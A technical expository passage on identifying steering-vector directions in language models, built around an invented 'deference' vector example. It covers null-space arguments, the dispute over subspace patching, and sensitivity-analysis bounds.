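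The two searches shared none of their top five heads in any model, and between zero and four of their top 20. In the larger Llama model, function vectors for different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although some trace of the format remained.

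To test steering, the researchers mixed three examples of antonyms with two of translation into French, so that the model would normally continue with a translation. For the word "salty", the larger Llama model gave 49% to the first part of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors taken from each format:

| Source of the vector | Function vector: largest rise | Concept vector: largest rise |
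|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word for sweet, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The multiple-choice prompts put their answers in brackets, and the function vector reproduced the bracket instead of the antonym. This example tests a single word, and the researchers had tuned the strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Across all relations, function vectors generally had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

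Concept vectors, however, had little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to amplify a relation that is already present and aren't simply a cleaner replacement for function vectors. When Opiełka and colleagues moved head outputs from one format to another, the heads with the largest effects again included some of the function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads. The heads that represent the relation most consistently are therefore not the ones that mainly produce the answer.

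The results apply only partly to paired prompts, because function vectors are sums of head outputs, with no subtraction. If both prompts in a pair are multiple-choice questions, subtracting their activations cancels whatever they share because of the format. Subtraction doesn't help if the model represents "antonym in a multiple-choice question" differently from "antonym in an open question", and the cosines don't show whether it does. A similarity of 0.90 between different relations implies that the part specific to each relation accounts for only about a tenth of a vector's squared length. Even if that part were identical in every format, the cosine between formats could be as low as 0.1, which would also make the vectors nearly orthogonal.

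### Directions from two million matched stories

A team concerned about its pairs can write many more, with greater variety. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) automated this for 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety, such as honest admission of one's limits against overclaiming. For each pair, a person wrote a description of one or two sentences with a language model's help. One of two other language models then invented a setup and wrote two stories from it, one for each side, with the same characters and course of events. The 2,072,000 stories, 1,000 for each side of each pair, cover five languages and ten genres and cost about $500 to generate. The researchers ran the stories through other models, averaged the activations over each story after its first 50 tokens, and subtracted one side's average from the other's.

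Estimates of a direction agreed more closely as the number of stories grew. Two vectors built from separate sets of eight stories per side had a typical cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. This rose to 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories per side, and to 0.994 to 0.995 with 500. Telling the two sides apart took far less data. Given one new story from each side, even the vectors built from eight stories per side scored the right story higher in 81% to 93% of comparisons, so good classification is weak evidence that a direction is accurate.

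Changing the source of the stories affected the vectors more than sampling did. Vectors built from one generator's stories had a cosine of about 0.87 with vectors built from the other's, an angle of about 30 degrees. The angle between vectors from two random halves of the combined set was 6 degrees. More stories from the same two generators would shrink the 6-degree angle but leave most of the 30-degree one. The two generators evidently write the same contrast differently, which produces systematic differences between their vectors. In the invented example, ignoring formality, an angle of 30 degrees would separate a set of pairs with a warmth shift of 0.4 from one with a shift of about 0.1.

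Vectors built from one generator's stories still classified another's almost perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the disagreement. Agreement between the two halves also doesn't show that a direction represents only the intended concept, because both halves contain the same generators' patterns. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high reading on one of their vectors may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

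A different pair of average differences from the same model can disagree much more. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built two average-difference vectors for one behaviour, each from a different kind of contrast data. Their cosine similarity was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Vectors the study found by optimisation were almost at right angles to both and steered about as well.

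Scherbakov and colleagues also argue that the direction depends on the chosen opposite as well as the concept. In their example, a "calm" vector measured against the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, mainly reflects the difference between pleasant and unpleasant, while one measured against "anxious" is more specific. The invented team contrasted deference with checking claims against the evidence. If it had contrasted the same deferential prompts with an assistant who contradicts the user on principle, it would probably have obtained a different vector and given it the same name.

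## When different directions have the same measured effect

A different deference vector might also have raised agreement from 30% to 60%. Later layers respond strongly to some changes in an activation and weakly to others, so two vectors that differ only in ways that barely affect the later layers will have similar steering effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue from this that steering results cannot identify a unique direction. Their mathematical argument is useful but narrower than it first appears, and their experiments add little to it.

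### The null-space argument

A model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. A small change to one entry of an activation changes each logit slightly. The Jacobian, J, is the grid of numbers that lists these sensitivities, with a row for each logit and a column for each entry of the activation. For a small strength α, adding αv to the activation changes the logits by approximately

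αJv

To get Jv, multiply each column of J by the matching entry of v and add up the results. Now suppose that Ju = 0 for some other vector u. Then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u changes the logits exactly as much as v does. The vectors with Ju = 0 make up the null space of J. Every multiple of u is also in the null space, so a single non-zero u is enough to produce infinitely many vectors with the same first-order effect as v.

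Take the vector (2, 2, 0) from the previous section, where the first entry was deference and the second was warmth. Suppose that the model answers with one word, "agree" or "disagree", and that for one prompt the rows of J are

agree: (0.2, 0.2, 0)
disagree: (−0.1, −0.1, 0.3)

At strength 1, the vector (2, 2, 0) raises the "agree" logit by 0.8 and lowers the "disagree" logit by 0.4. This raises the "agree" logit by 1.2 relative to the "disagree" logit, which takes the probability of agreement from 30% to 59%. The vector u = (2, −2, 0) changes neither logit, because its first two entries cancel in both rows. Adding u to (2, 2, 0) gives (4, 0, 0), which is pure deference, and subtracting it gives (0, 4, 0), which is pure warmth. Like (2, 2, 0), both of these vectors raise the probability of agreement to 59%.

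### One prompt and many prompts

The Jacobian changes with the prompt, so a second prompt can distinguish directions that have the same measured effect on the first. Suppose the second prompt has the same "disagree" row, but its "agree" row is (0.2, 0.1, 0). The mixed vector now raises the "agree" logit by 0.6, while pure deference raises it by 0.8 and pure warmth by 0.4. A vector u goes undetected across a set of prompts only if it lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. In this example, only the zero vector lies in both null spaces, so the two prompts together uniquely identify (2, 2, 0).

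Venkatesh and Kurapath also note in an appendix that more prompts don't help if all the prompts share a null space, but they don't show that real prompts share one. Elsewhere they write that the null space depends on the model's weights and not on the choice of prompts. This conflicts with their own formula, in which J depends on the prompt.

Even for a single prompt, J may have no null space. They roughly estimate that a modern model has about 4,000 entries in its activation and 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and they acknowledge that a grid with more rows than columns could respond to every direction. Their proof requires J to ignore at least one direction, and for that they rely on evidence that such grids have low "effective rank", which is the number of directions that affect the logits more than negligibly. A vector outside those directions still has a weak effect, so adding it to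 v gives only a near-equivalent, and adding a large enough multiple of it would noticeably change the output.

The fewer outputs a study measures, the more directions can have the same measured effect. Few teams compare all 50,000 logits. If the invented team measures agreement on 100 questions, it has 100 agreement rates, and to first order each rate depends on one weighted sum of the entries in the added vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per activation, so at least 3,996 independent directions would change none of the 100 rates. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for tests that perturb a model's inputs, which need at least n independent perturbations to determine n unknown numbers.

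All of this holds only for small strengths. The error in the approximation αJv grows with the square of α, so the approximation may be inaccurate at strengths that visibly change a model's behaviour. Two vectors that have the same measured effect at low strength can therefore have different effects at higher strength.

### The experiments and their weaknesses

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. For each trait, they averaged the differences over 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a formal message and a request for a casual one. They then added a random vector at right angles to this average and compared the text produced with the original and altered vectors. A program scored each text from 0 to 1 based on counts of marker words and features such as sentence length.

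The paper reports the comparison as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible. The latest version of the paper covers five traits, and the average d is about 0.12 to 0.13. An earlier version covered formality, politeness and humour, with averages of 0.08 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama. On these figures, the altered vectors look equivalent to the originals.

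But a small difference between two steered outputs means little unless steering changed the output. The paper has no table of trait scores with and without steering. In the earlier version, the random perpendicular vector alone scored between 95.6% and 101.5% as high as the real steering vector on every trait. If the random vector were in the null space, it would have had no effect on its own. The simplest explanation is that neither vector did much. For example, if unsteered text scores 0.89 for formality and steered text scores 0.90, a vector of zeros would score 99% as high as the steering vector.

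There are signs that this happened. The researchers say that scores ran into the top of the scale. They also describe a 0.022 gap in formality as less than 2.5%, which suggests that the texts scored around 0.9 out of 1 and had little room to rise.

The differences were not always small, either. When the earlier version repeated the comparison with four kinds of prompt, including medical and legal topics, emails and ethical dilemmas, d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 over 24 conditions. The researchers had set d below 0.2 as the result to expect from equivalent vectors. None of the 24 conditions met that standard, but they still describe the vectors as largely equivalent.

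The logits are a more sensitive test than the trait scores, and they are evidence against the null-space explanation. Adding a true null-space vector would leave the logits unchanged. In the latest version, adding the right-angled vector moved Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as far as steering itself had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far.

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion because they divide this shift by another one, the change in the logits when a random vector replaces v entirely. The ratio is below 1 for every trait, and they take this as support. But replacing v removes its effect and also adds the random vector's effect. If the first has size s, the second has size t and the two are at right angles, the total is √(s² + t²). The ratio is then

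t / √(s² + t²)

which is below 1 whatever the model does. When s and t are equal, it is 0.71.

They also try to estimate how large the null space is by collecting activations from 200 prompts and counting the directions in which the activations vary. Two hundred points cannot vary in more than 200 directions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions this method will count at least 95% of the dimensions as empty, even if the model uses every one. Variation is also the wrong thing to measure, because the output may respond strongly when steering pushes the activation in a direction along which it hardly varies in ordinary text.

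The printed fractions are also miscalculated. They equal 1 − rank/1,000, but the activations have 2,048 entries in Qwen and 4,096 in Llama. With the right dimensions, the fractions would be 0.93 to 0.94 for Qwen and about 0.985 for Llama. The mistake makes the supposed null space look smaller, so it doesn't favour the paper's conclusion. But an earlier version put the fraction at only 0.20 to 0.25, so the true size is uncertain.

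Two methods of extracting a vector for the same trait gave vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32. At −0.54, the vectors are about 123 degrees apart, so they point in partly opposite directions. This would show that very different directions have the same effect only if both vectors clearly changed the trait, which is uncertain because the scores are missing.

A researcher can test this directly by computing J for each prompt, finding a vector u that J maps nearly to zero on all of them, and adding a large multiple of u to a steering vector that clearly outperforms random directions. If the behaviour stays the same, the original and modified steering vectors are equivalent on those prompts. For now, the better evidence comes from the study of chain-of-thought faithfulness in the previous section, in which optimisation found vectors that steered about as well as the average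 differences, though they were almost at right angles to them.

An early abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* was more optimistic, stating that "identifiability can be recovered" under four conditions: statistically independent concepts, sparse vectors (those with few non-zero entries), data from several environments, and directions that stay consistent from layer to layer. An early version of the paper argued for all four, with heavy caveats. It called independence between traits such as formality and politeness an idealisation, and said that the mathematical property needed for sparse recovery typically does not hold by itself. A later version says that the researchers did not test whether independence, sparsity or invariance constraints recover a unique direction. These are reasonable ideas for future experiments, but the paper does not show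 that they work.

### What the data still identify

Venkatesh and Kurapath call steering vectors "fundamentally non-identifiable", but this does not cast doubt on measured steering effects. The invented team's vector raised agreement by 30 points, and that would still be true if a thousand other vectors had the same effect.

In the toy example, someone who saw only the two logit changes on the first prompt could not tell whether the first entry of the added vector was 2, 4 or 0. But the first two entries add up to 4 in all three cases, so the data identify their sum. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* proves more generally that data of this kind determine a weighted sum of the unknowns if and only if adding any vector in the null space leaves that sum unchanged. Agreement on the tested prompts meets this condition by construction, but the amount of deference in the vector does not, since pure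 deference, pure warmth and an even mixture all produce 59% agreement.

Recorded activations distinguish those three vectors, but the team cannot tell from its pairs which one is pure deference. Data can therefore point-identify a direction's measured effect without identifying that direction as *the* deference direction.

There are also limits to predicting a vector's effect without running the steered model. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that the difference vector alone is not enough to predict whether steering will help or hurt the target concept. Under its assumptions, several hidden arrangements of concepts produce the same difference vector, and in some of them the interference from other concepts may be larger than the intended effect.

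### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued about null spaces in connection with another technique. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of one component, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Subspace patching copies only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction v of length 1. If p₁ and p₂ are the positions of the first and second activations along v, the patch changes the second activation, h₂, to

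h₂ + (p₁ − p₂)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the later layers ignore the first and respond to the second. The first entry is 4 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, and the second is 0 for both. Patching along the diagonal between the two entries adds (2, 2) to the Colosseum's activation. The second entry is now 2, a value that neither prompt produced, so the answer may change.

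The ignored entry matters here because it sets the size of the patch. In steering, the researcher chooses the size, so the part of a vector in the null space has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. In their main task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". They searched one MLP layer, a part of the network that processes each token's numbers separately, and found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They called the result an "interpretability illusion" and gave reasons to expect it in many MLP layers. The final step of an MLP layer in GPT-2 compresses a list of numbers to a quarter of its length, so it must have a large null space.

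They did not reject patching altogether. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encoded the same information and passed further checks, and they argued that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. Most contrastive steering acts on the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, replied within weeks. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* objects to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it, which removes the null-space part of a direction and repeats the patch. If the effect shrinks a lot, the direction counts as illusory.

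They applied the test to a tiny network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies its input. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal. Patching that unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. With the null-space part removed, the output rises by only 0.8, or 20% of the full change, so the test rejects the correct direction.

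In this network, the test even rates the suspect direction above the correct one. The suspect direction runs diagonally between the first and second units. Patching along it also gives an output of 5, although the second unit is zero for every ordinary input. With its null-space part removed, the output is 2.6, so 40% of the full change remains.

Wu and colleagues also doubted that the GPT-2 experiment had found anything. Patches in the MLP layers produced the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. In their own work on another model, comparable figures were around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the gap between the logits of the two names, which can shrink considerably without changing the model's answer.

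The reply is convincing about the test, but it doesn't remove the original worry, because both patches in the tiny network give an output of 5 and only one uses the unit that normally carries the signal. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what the units do when nobody intervenes. Wu and colleagues would call the second pathway a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. That fairly describes what the network can do, but it would be a mistake to report the pathway as how the network copies its input.

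Later work has shifted from calling such effects illusions to working out which unusual activations matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats a departure from the usual activations as harmless to many claims if it lies in the "behavioral null-space", the set of changes that leave the output the same on a chosen set of inputs. It treats a departure as harmful if it recruits hidden pathways or causes dormant changes in behaviour that appear only on other inputs. In the tiny network, patching along the diagonal produces both kinds of departure. It moves the first unit from 1 to 3, which does not affect the output, and the second from 0 to 2, which opens a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

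This definition depends on the chosen inputs, so a change that makes no difference on one set can matter on another. If the hypothetical team found a second vector that had the same effect as its deference vector on every geography question, the two might still produce different rates of agreement with users' false claims about medicine.

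## Computing bounds on the effect of the concept alone

The invented team's runs don't show the concept-only effect of deference, but they rule out some values for it, and each further assumption rules out more. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends first working out what the data imply under weak assumptions that most people would accept, then seeing how much each stronger assumption adds.

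### The range, one assumption at a time

Before the team runs anything, the effect could be anywhere between −1, a fall of 100 percentage points, and +1, a rise of 100. The 30% baseline halves that range. If deference alone rose, the model would agree with the false claim in somewhere between 0% and 100% of responses, so the effect lies in

[0 − 0.30, 1 − 0.30] = [−0.30, +0.70]

This range requires no assumption about deference or warmth, but we can't tell from it whether deference makes agreement more or less common. We can't yet use the 60% rate to narrow the range, because deference and warmth both rose in the steered runs.

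To use the steered rate, the team has to assume something about how the two effects combine. The simplest assumption is additivity, meaning that they add up. The vector carries 0.4 units of warmth for each unit of deference, a figure that reflects how the team wrote its pairs, so

0.30 = d + 0.4w

Here d is the effect of deference, and w is the effect per unit of warmth, measured over increases in warmth of the size found in the vector. Rearranging gives d = 0.30 − 0.4w, so any bound on w gives a bound on d.

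Additivity alone narrows the range only slightly, to [−0.30, +0.60]. Only 30% of responses agreed initially, so the warmth in the vector could have lowered agreement by at most 30 points, and deference could have raised it by at most 60.

If the team also assumes that a unit of warmth changes agreement by at most 50 points in either direction, then w is between −0.5 and 0.5, and d is between 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. If the team further assumes that warmth never lowers agreement, w is between 0 and 0.5, and the range for d shrinks to [0.10, 0.30]. As with the missing men in Minneapolis, assuming the direction of the error makes the usual answer, here 0.30, one end of the range.

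Finally, the team might test warmth separately by making its prompts friendlier and changing as little else as possible. If these tests place w between 0.2 and 0.3, the range is [0.18, 0.22].

| Assumption added | What it rests on | Range for deference alone | Range if an interaction of up to 10 points is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the 30% baseline | Data | −0.30 to 0.70 | −0.30 to 0.70 |
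| The two effects add | Judgement, partly testable | −0.30 to 0.60 | −0.30 to 0.70 |
| Warmth effect at most 0.5 in size | Judgement | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| Warmth effect not negative | Judgement with indirect evidence | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Warmth effect between 0.2 and 0.3 | Separate tests | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.32 |

The indirect evidence that the warmth effect is positive comes from models trained to be warmer, not from steered ones, so the sign is still partly a judgement. The last row uses measurements of friendly wording in a prompt, so the team has to assume that warmth from a vector works the same way.

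It also has to measure both on the same scale, because the calculation uses only their product, 0.4w. A warmth effect from another study can be used only if its units match.

### When the effects do not add

Without additivity, the equation has a third term:

0.30 = d + 0.4w + i

The interaction, i, is the extra change that appears only when deference and warmth rise together. In an extreme case, the vector might raise agreement only because it raises both, so d and w would be zero and i would be 0.30. A team that assumed additivity and correctly measured w as zero would conclude that deference alone raises agreement by 30 points, even though deference alone has no effect.

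If i could take any value, every range that relies on additivity would revert to [−0.30, +0.70]. If i is at most 10 points in either direction, the ranges widen as shown in the last column of the table. The narrowest range widens most in proportion, from 4 points to 24.

Some interaction is likely because the outcome is a probability. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as a narcissist while varying the number of example answers in the prompt. Within a moderate range of strengths, steering shifted the log-odds of the behaviour (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't) in proportion to the strength. The probability therefore followed an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%. The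 effects of steering and examples added up in log-odds, and a formula based on this predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98.

Bigelow and colleagues combined a vector with examples, not two concepts in one vector. But if deference and warmth also add in log-odds, the invented team's ranges hardly change. Going from 30% to 60% is a shift of 1.25 in log-odds. If warmth alone would take the model from 30% to 40%, it contributes 0.44 of that shift. The remaining 0.81 would take the model from 30% to 49%. The deference effect is then 19 points, compared with 20 if the effects add in percentage points. The range [0.18, 0.22] becomes [0.17, 0.21], and [0.10, 0.50] becomes [0.09, 0.55].

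The error is much larger when the baseline is close to zero. If the model went from 5% to 60% and the two concepts contributed equal shifts in log-odds, each alone would raise it only to 22%. The separate effects would be 17 points each, or 34 in total, while the combined effect is 55.

The team can partly test additivity by using the friendlier prompts with and without steering. If friendlier wording raises agreement from 30% to 40% in the unsteered model, it should also raise it from 60% to 70% in the steered one. A clearly different result would show that warmth interacts with something in the vector. A result near 70% would not show whether the effects add in percentage points or in log-odds, since both predict 70%, but the choice makes little difference at these rates.

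Adding steering vectors together need not add their effects. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), every method of combining vectors expressed the intended traits less well as the number of traits grew. With four traits, most methods had no effect or a negative one. These vectors were built separately, so the result may not carry over to one vector that mixes two concepts.

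*ORBIT* (2026) warns that summed vectors can cancel or over-amplify each other. At one layer, the cosine similarity was −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". These angles are weaker evidence against additivity, because if the later layers respond linearly, the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects, whatever the angle between the vectors. Braun suggests that unintended changes to other features grow with the steering strength, which would make additivity most credible when the added vectors are small.

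### Isolated and natural effects

Researchers who study how readers respond to text have a more general method for the same problem. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025) study how one attribute of a text, such as humour, affects its readers. Funny film scripts may also be more optimistic, so comparing funny scripts with unfunny ones measures the combined effect of humour and whatever accompanies it, which they call the natural effect. The isolated effect is the effect of humour when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both conditions. In the invented experiment, the measured steering effect resembles a natural effect, and the concept-only effect is an isolated one.

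Write Y(1, r) for a reader's response to a text that has the attribute and whose remaining content is r, and Y(0, r) for the response to the same content without the attribute. The isolated effect is the average of

Y(1, r) − Y(0, r)

over readers and over a distribution of r that the researcher chooses. Lin and colleagues offer two practical choices: the content of all texts in the collection, or only the content of texts that have the attribute. The choice matters when effects interact. If deference raised agreement by 20 points at ordinary warmth and by 25 at raised warmth, both figures would be correct isolated effects, for different distributions of warmth.

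Nobody can record everything else in a text, so the researcher replaces it with a summary. This could be a list of word categories that appear in the text, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. The method then fits two models:

- An outcome model, g, predicts the reader's response from the attribute and the summary.
- A classifier estimates p, the probability that a text with this summary has the attribute. When the target distribution is the whole collection, a text with the attribute gets the weight γ = 1/p, and a text without it gets γ = −1/(1 − p).

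The weights correct for imbalance. If funny scripts are rarely gloomy, the few that are gloomy get more weight. The estimate combines both models and is unbiased if either is correct.

### Fidelity, overlap and the bound

The summary leaves things out, and the estimate may be biased as a result. Lin and colleagues limit this bias with two quantities that the data provide, both of which are better when smaller. Fidelity, σ², is the average squared error of the outcome model, and overlap, ν², is the average squared weight:

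σ² = E[(Y − g)²]

ν² = E[γ²]

The bound is then

|bias|² ≤ σ²ν²C_Y²C_D²

The researcher has to choose two sensitivity parameters, C_Y and C_D. C_Y² is the share of the leftover variation in responses that the omitted content would explain. C_D² is the proportion by which ν² would rise if the summary included that content. The isolated effect lies within σνC_YC_D of the estimate, apart from sampling error.

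Suppose the team collects existing prompts instead of steering the model. Half of them ask the model to defer to the user. The model agrees with false claims in 60% of responses to these prompts and in 30% of responses to the others. Of the deferential prompts, 70% are warm, compared with 30% of the others, so average warmth again differs by 0.4. The team hasn't measured warmth or anything else, so its summary is empty.

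A yes-or-no answer with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.24 for the deferential prompts and 0.21 for the others, so σ² is 0.225. Without a summary, every prompt has a 50% chance of being deferential. All weights are therefore 2 or −2, and ν² is 4. Knowing a prompt's warmth would move that chance to 70% or 30% and raise ν² to 1/(0.7 × 0.3), or 4.76, so C_D² is 0.19. If warmth changed agreement by 50 points for both kinds of prompt, it would explain 0.5² × 0.21/0.225 of the leftover variation, so C_Y² is 0.233. The largest possible bias is

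√(0.225 × 4 × 0.233 × 0.19) = 0.20

and the range is [0.10, 0.50], the same as under the simple additive equation with the same cap on warmth. The general formula does not itself require additivity, because C_Y covers everything that warmth explains, including interactions.

The bound comes from *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021), which gives an exact formula for the bias from omitted variables. The formula has one more factor than the bound, ρ, which is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the outcome model and in the weights. An omitted variable that strongly affects both causes no bias if those errors are uncorrelated. The bound above assumes the worst case, in which they are perfectly correlated. Chernozhukov and colleagues also note that the observed data sometimes allow a tighter range. In the example, the upper end is slightly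 too high, because it would require a negative agreement rate among warm prompts that don't ask for deference.

The robustness value condenses the calculation into one number:

RV = |τ/(σν)|

where τ is the estimated effect. It is the value of C_Y × C_D at which the range reaches zero, so that the sign of the effect is no longer certain. In the example it is 0.30/0.95, or 0.32. With a 50-point warmth effect the product is 0.21, which leaves the range above zero. Warmth would need an effect of 75 points to account for the whole difference.

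Chernozhukov and colleagues define the robustness value differently, so values from the two papers are not comparable. Theirs is the share of leftover variation that an omitted factor would have to explain, in both the outcome and the treatment, before the confidence interval included zero. Ignoring sampling error, it would be 27% in the example.

### Why richer summaries can backfire

A richer summary gives the outcome model more information, so σ² usually falls. But it also makes the attribute easier to predict. If almost every text with a certain summary has the attribute, there are few texts without it to compare them with, and those few get very large weights. For a given p, the average squared weight is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when p is 50%, about 11 when it is 90% and about 101 when it is 99%.

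Suppose the team summarises its prompts with an embedding, which cuts σ² from 0.225 to 0.15 but lets the classifier label each prompt as deferential or not with 99% confidence. Then σν rises from 0.95 to 3.9. If the estimated effect stays at 0.30, the robustness value drops from 0.32 to 0.08. An embedding leaves out less than an empty summary, so the team could defend smaller values of C_Y and C_D, and the lower robustness value isn't necessarily a worse result. Robustness values for different summaries are comparable only if the information each summary omits is equally important.

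### Two validation tests

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon reviews. They picked the ten word categories that best predicted how many readers had voted a review helpful. They then replaced the real votes with a weighted sum of those categories plus noise, so they knew the true isolated effect of each category. They treated each category in turn as the attribute and put between two and nine of the others in the summary, using five groups of 1,000 reviews.

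The estimates generally approached the truth as the summary grew. The robustness value increased because better fidelity, which lowered σ², outweighed worse overlap, which raised ν². For several attributes, however, the estimates did not improve until the summary had about five categories. In a harder version with a nonlinear formula for the votes, the robustness value for internet slang stayed about the same up to six categories, then fell sharply at the point where the estimate began to move away from the truth.

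The other test used five groups of 1,012 Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. The attribute was which drug the user took, and the outcome was whether the user lost more than 5% of their starting weight. The true effect came from a clinical trial comparing 5 mg of tirzepatide with 1 mg of semaglutide. Lin and colleagues tried 11 summaries, ranging from word categories to embeddings.

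Almost all the estimates had the right sign. The estimate closest to the trial's result came from a summary that uses embeddings to score posts on word categories, and it also had one of the two highest robustness values. Compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers improved their overlap and moved their estimates inside the trial's confidence interval. But for every summary, the 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero, so the Reddit test is only weak evidence that the method works.

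The Amazon test is more convincing because the true effect was known exactly, though the test was also built to suit the method. Both tests mainly check the estimates. They don't show how often a researcher who had to guess C_Y and C_D would get a range that contains the true effect.

### From readers to activations

This method was built for readers' responses to text, not for activations. The easiest adaptation is to treat the language model as the reader, as in the example with existing prompts. The mathematics stays the same, but the result is the effect of deferential wording in a prompt, which may differ from the effect of adding deference to the activations. To study activations, a researcher has to redefine every part:

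| In the original method | With activations |
|---|---|
| A text | One run of the model on a prompt, with or without an added vector |
| The attribute | Whether deference is higher at the chosen layer |
| The rest of the text | Everything else in the activation |
| A reader's response | Whether the model agrees with the false claim |
| The distribution of the rest | A stated mix of warmth, formality and so on |

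Researchers studying human readers need to assign texts at random, so that a reader's character doesn't influence both which text they see and how they respond. This requirement is easier to meet with a model, because researchers can run every prompt under every condition.

The attribute is harder to define in an activation than in text. Anyone can check whether a review contains internet slang, but there is no agreed way to tell which part of an activation represents deference. Lin and colleagues treat the attribute as known and acknowledge that errors in detecting it would add further bias that their bound does not cover.

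Overlap is also a serious problem. A complete activation includes deference, so a summary of "everything else" has to leave deference out, which requires knowing its direction. The team's steered runs also have a simpler defect, which is that every one has 0.4 units more warmth than the same prompt without steering. Including this added warmth in the summary makes p always 0 or 1 and ν² infinite. Omitting it makes C_D infinite, because the added warmth perfectly predicts whether a run was steered.

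*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which applies the same formula at the travel company Booking.com, notes that the bounds are informative only if the omitted factors explain less than 100% of the treatment. So with a single fixed vector, the formula cannot narrow the team's range of [−0.30, +0.70]. To do that, it needs runs in which deference and warmth vary partly independently. The additive equation gives a narrower range from the single-vector runs only because it assumes how the two effects combine.

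### Choosing a sensitivity parameter

The most informative ranges all depend on a limit for warmth, and the team has to defend the limit it picks. Sometimes facts about the setting suggest one. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated how much eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, adds to people's financial assets. Using one of their models, they estimated an effect of $9,002 after adjusting for income, age and other measured factors. But firms that offer these plans may differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they add to employees' contributions.

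Employers often match contributions up to 5% of salary. Chernozhukov and colleagues reasoned that, over three years, this matching could explain at most 3% of all variation in assets, or about 4% of the variation that the measured factors left unexplained. They also allowed firm characteristics to explain about 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. Under these assumptions, the bias is at most $4,196, and the effect is between $4,808 and $13,196. Readers who dispute the 4% can check the reasoning behind it.

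Without such facts, researchers often benchmark the unmeasured factor by comparing it with a measured one. In the pension study, an unmeasured factor as strong as income could have overturned the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. Chernozhukov and colleagues consider the stronger factor implausible because they doubt that any hidden feature of a firm explains job choice better than pay does.

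McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, build the comparison into the assumption itself:

U ≤ ΓM

where U is the strength of the unmeasured factor, M is the strength of a measured one, and Γ is the sensitivity parameter. Suppose the invented team can measure the effect of formality and finds that one unit changes agreement by 10 points. If warmth matters at most as much as formality, Γ is 1, w is at most 0.1 in size and the deference effect is in [0.26, 0.34]. With Γ at 2 the range is [0.22, 0.38], and with Γ at 5 it is [0.10, 0.50]. It reaches zero when Γ is 7.5. The comparison requires comparable units, such as the typical variation of each feature across ordinary prompts.

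A team that doesn't know which off-target differences to measure could start by measuring the vector's side effects inside the model. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) does this for single features by adding a feature's direction and recording the changes in a fixed panel of features that are often active in later layers. These changes can suggest candidate differences, but they don't show how much each difference affects agreement.

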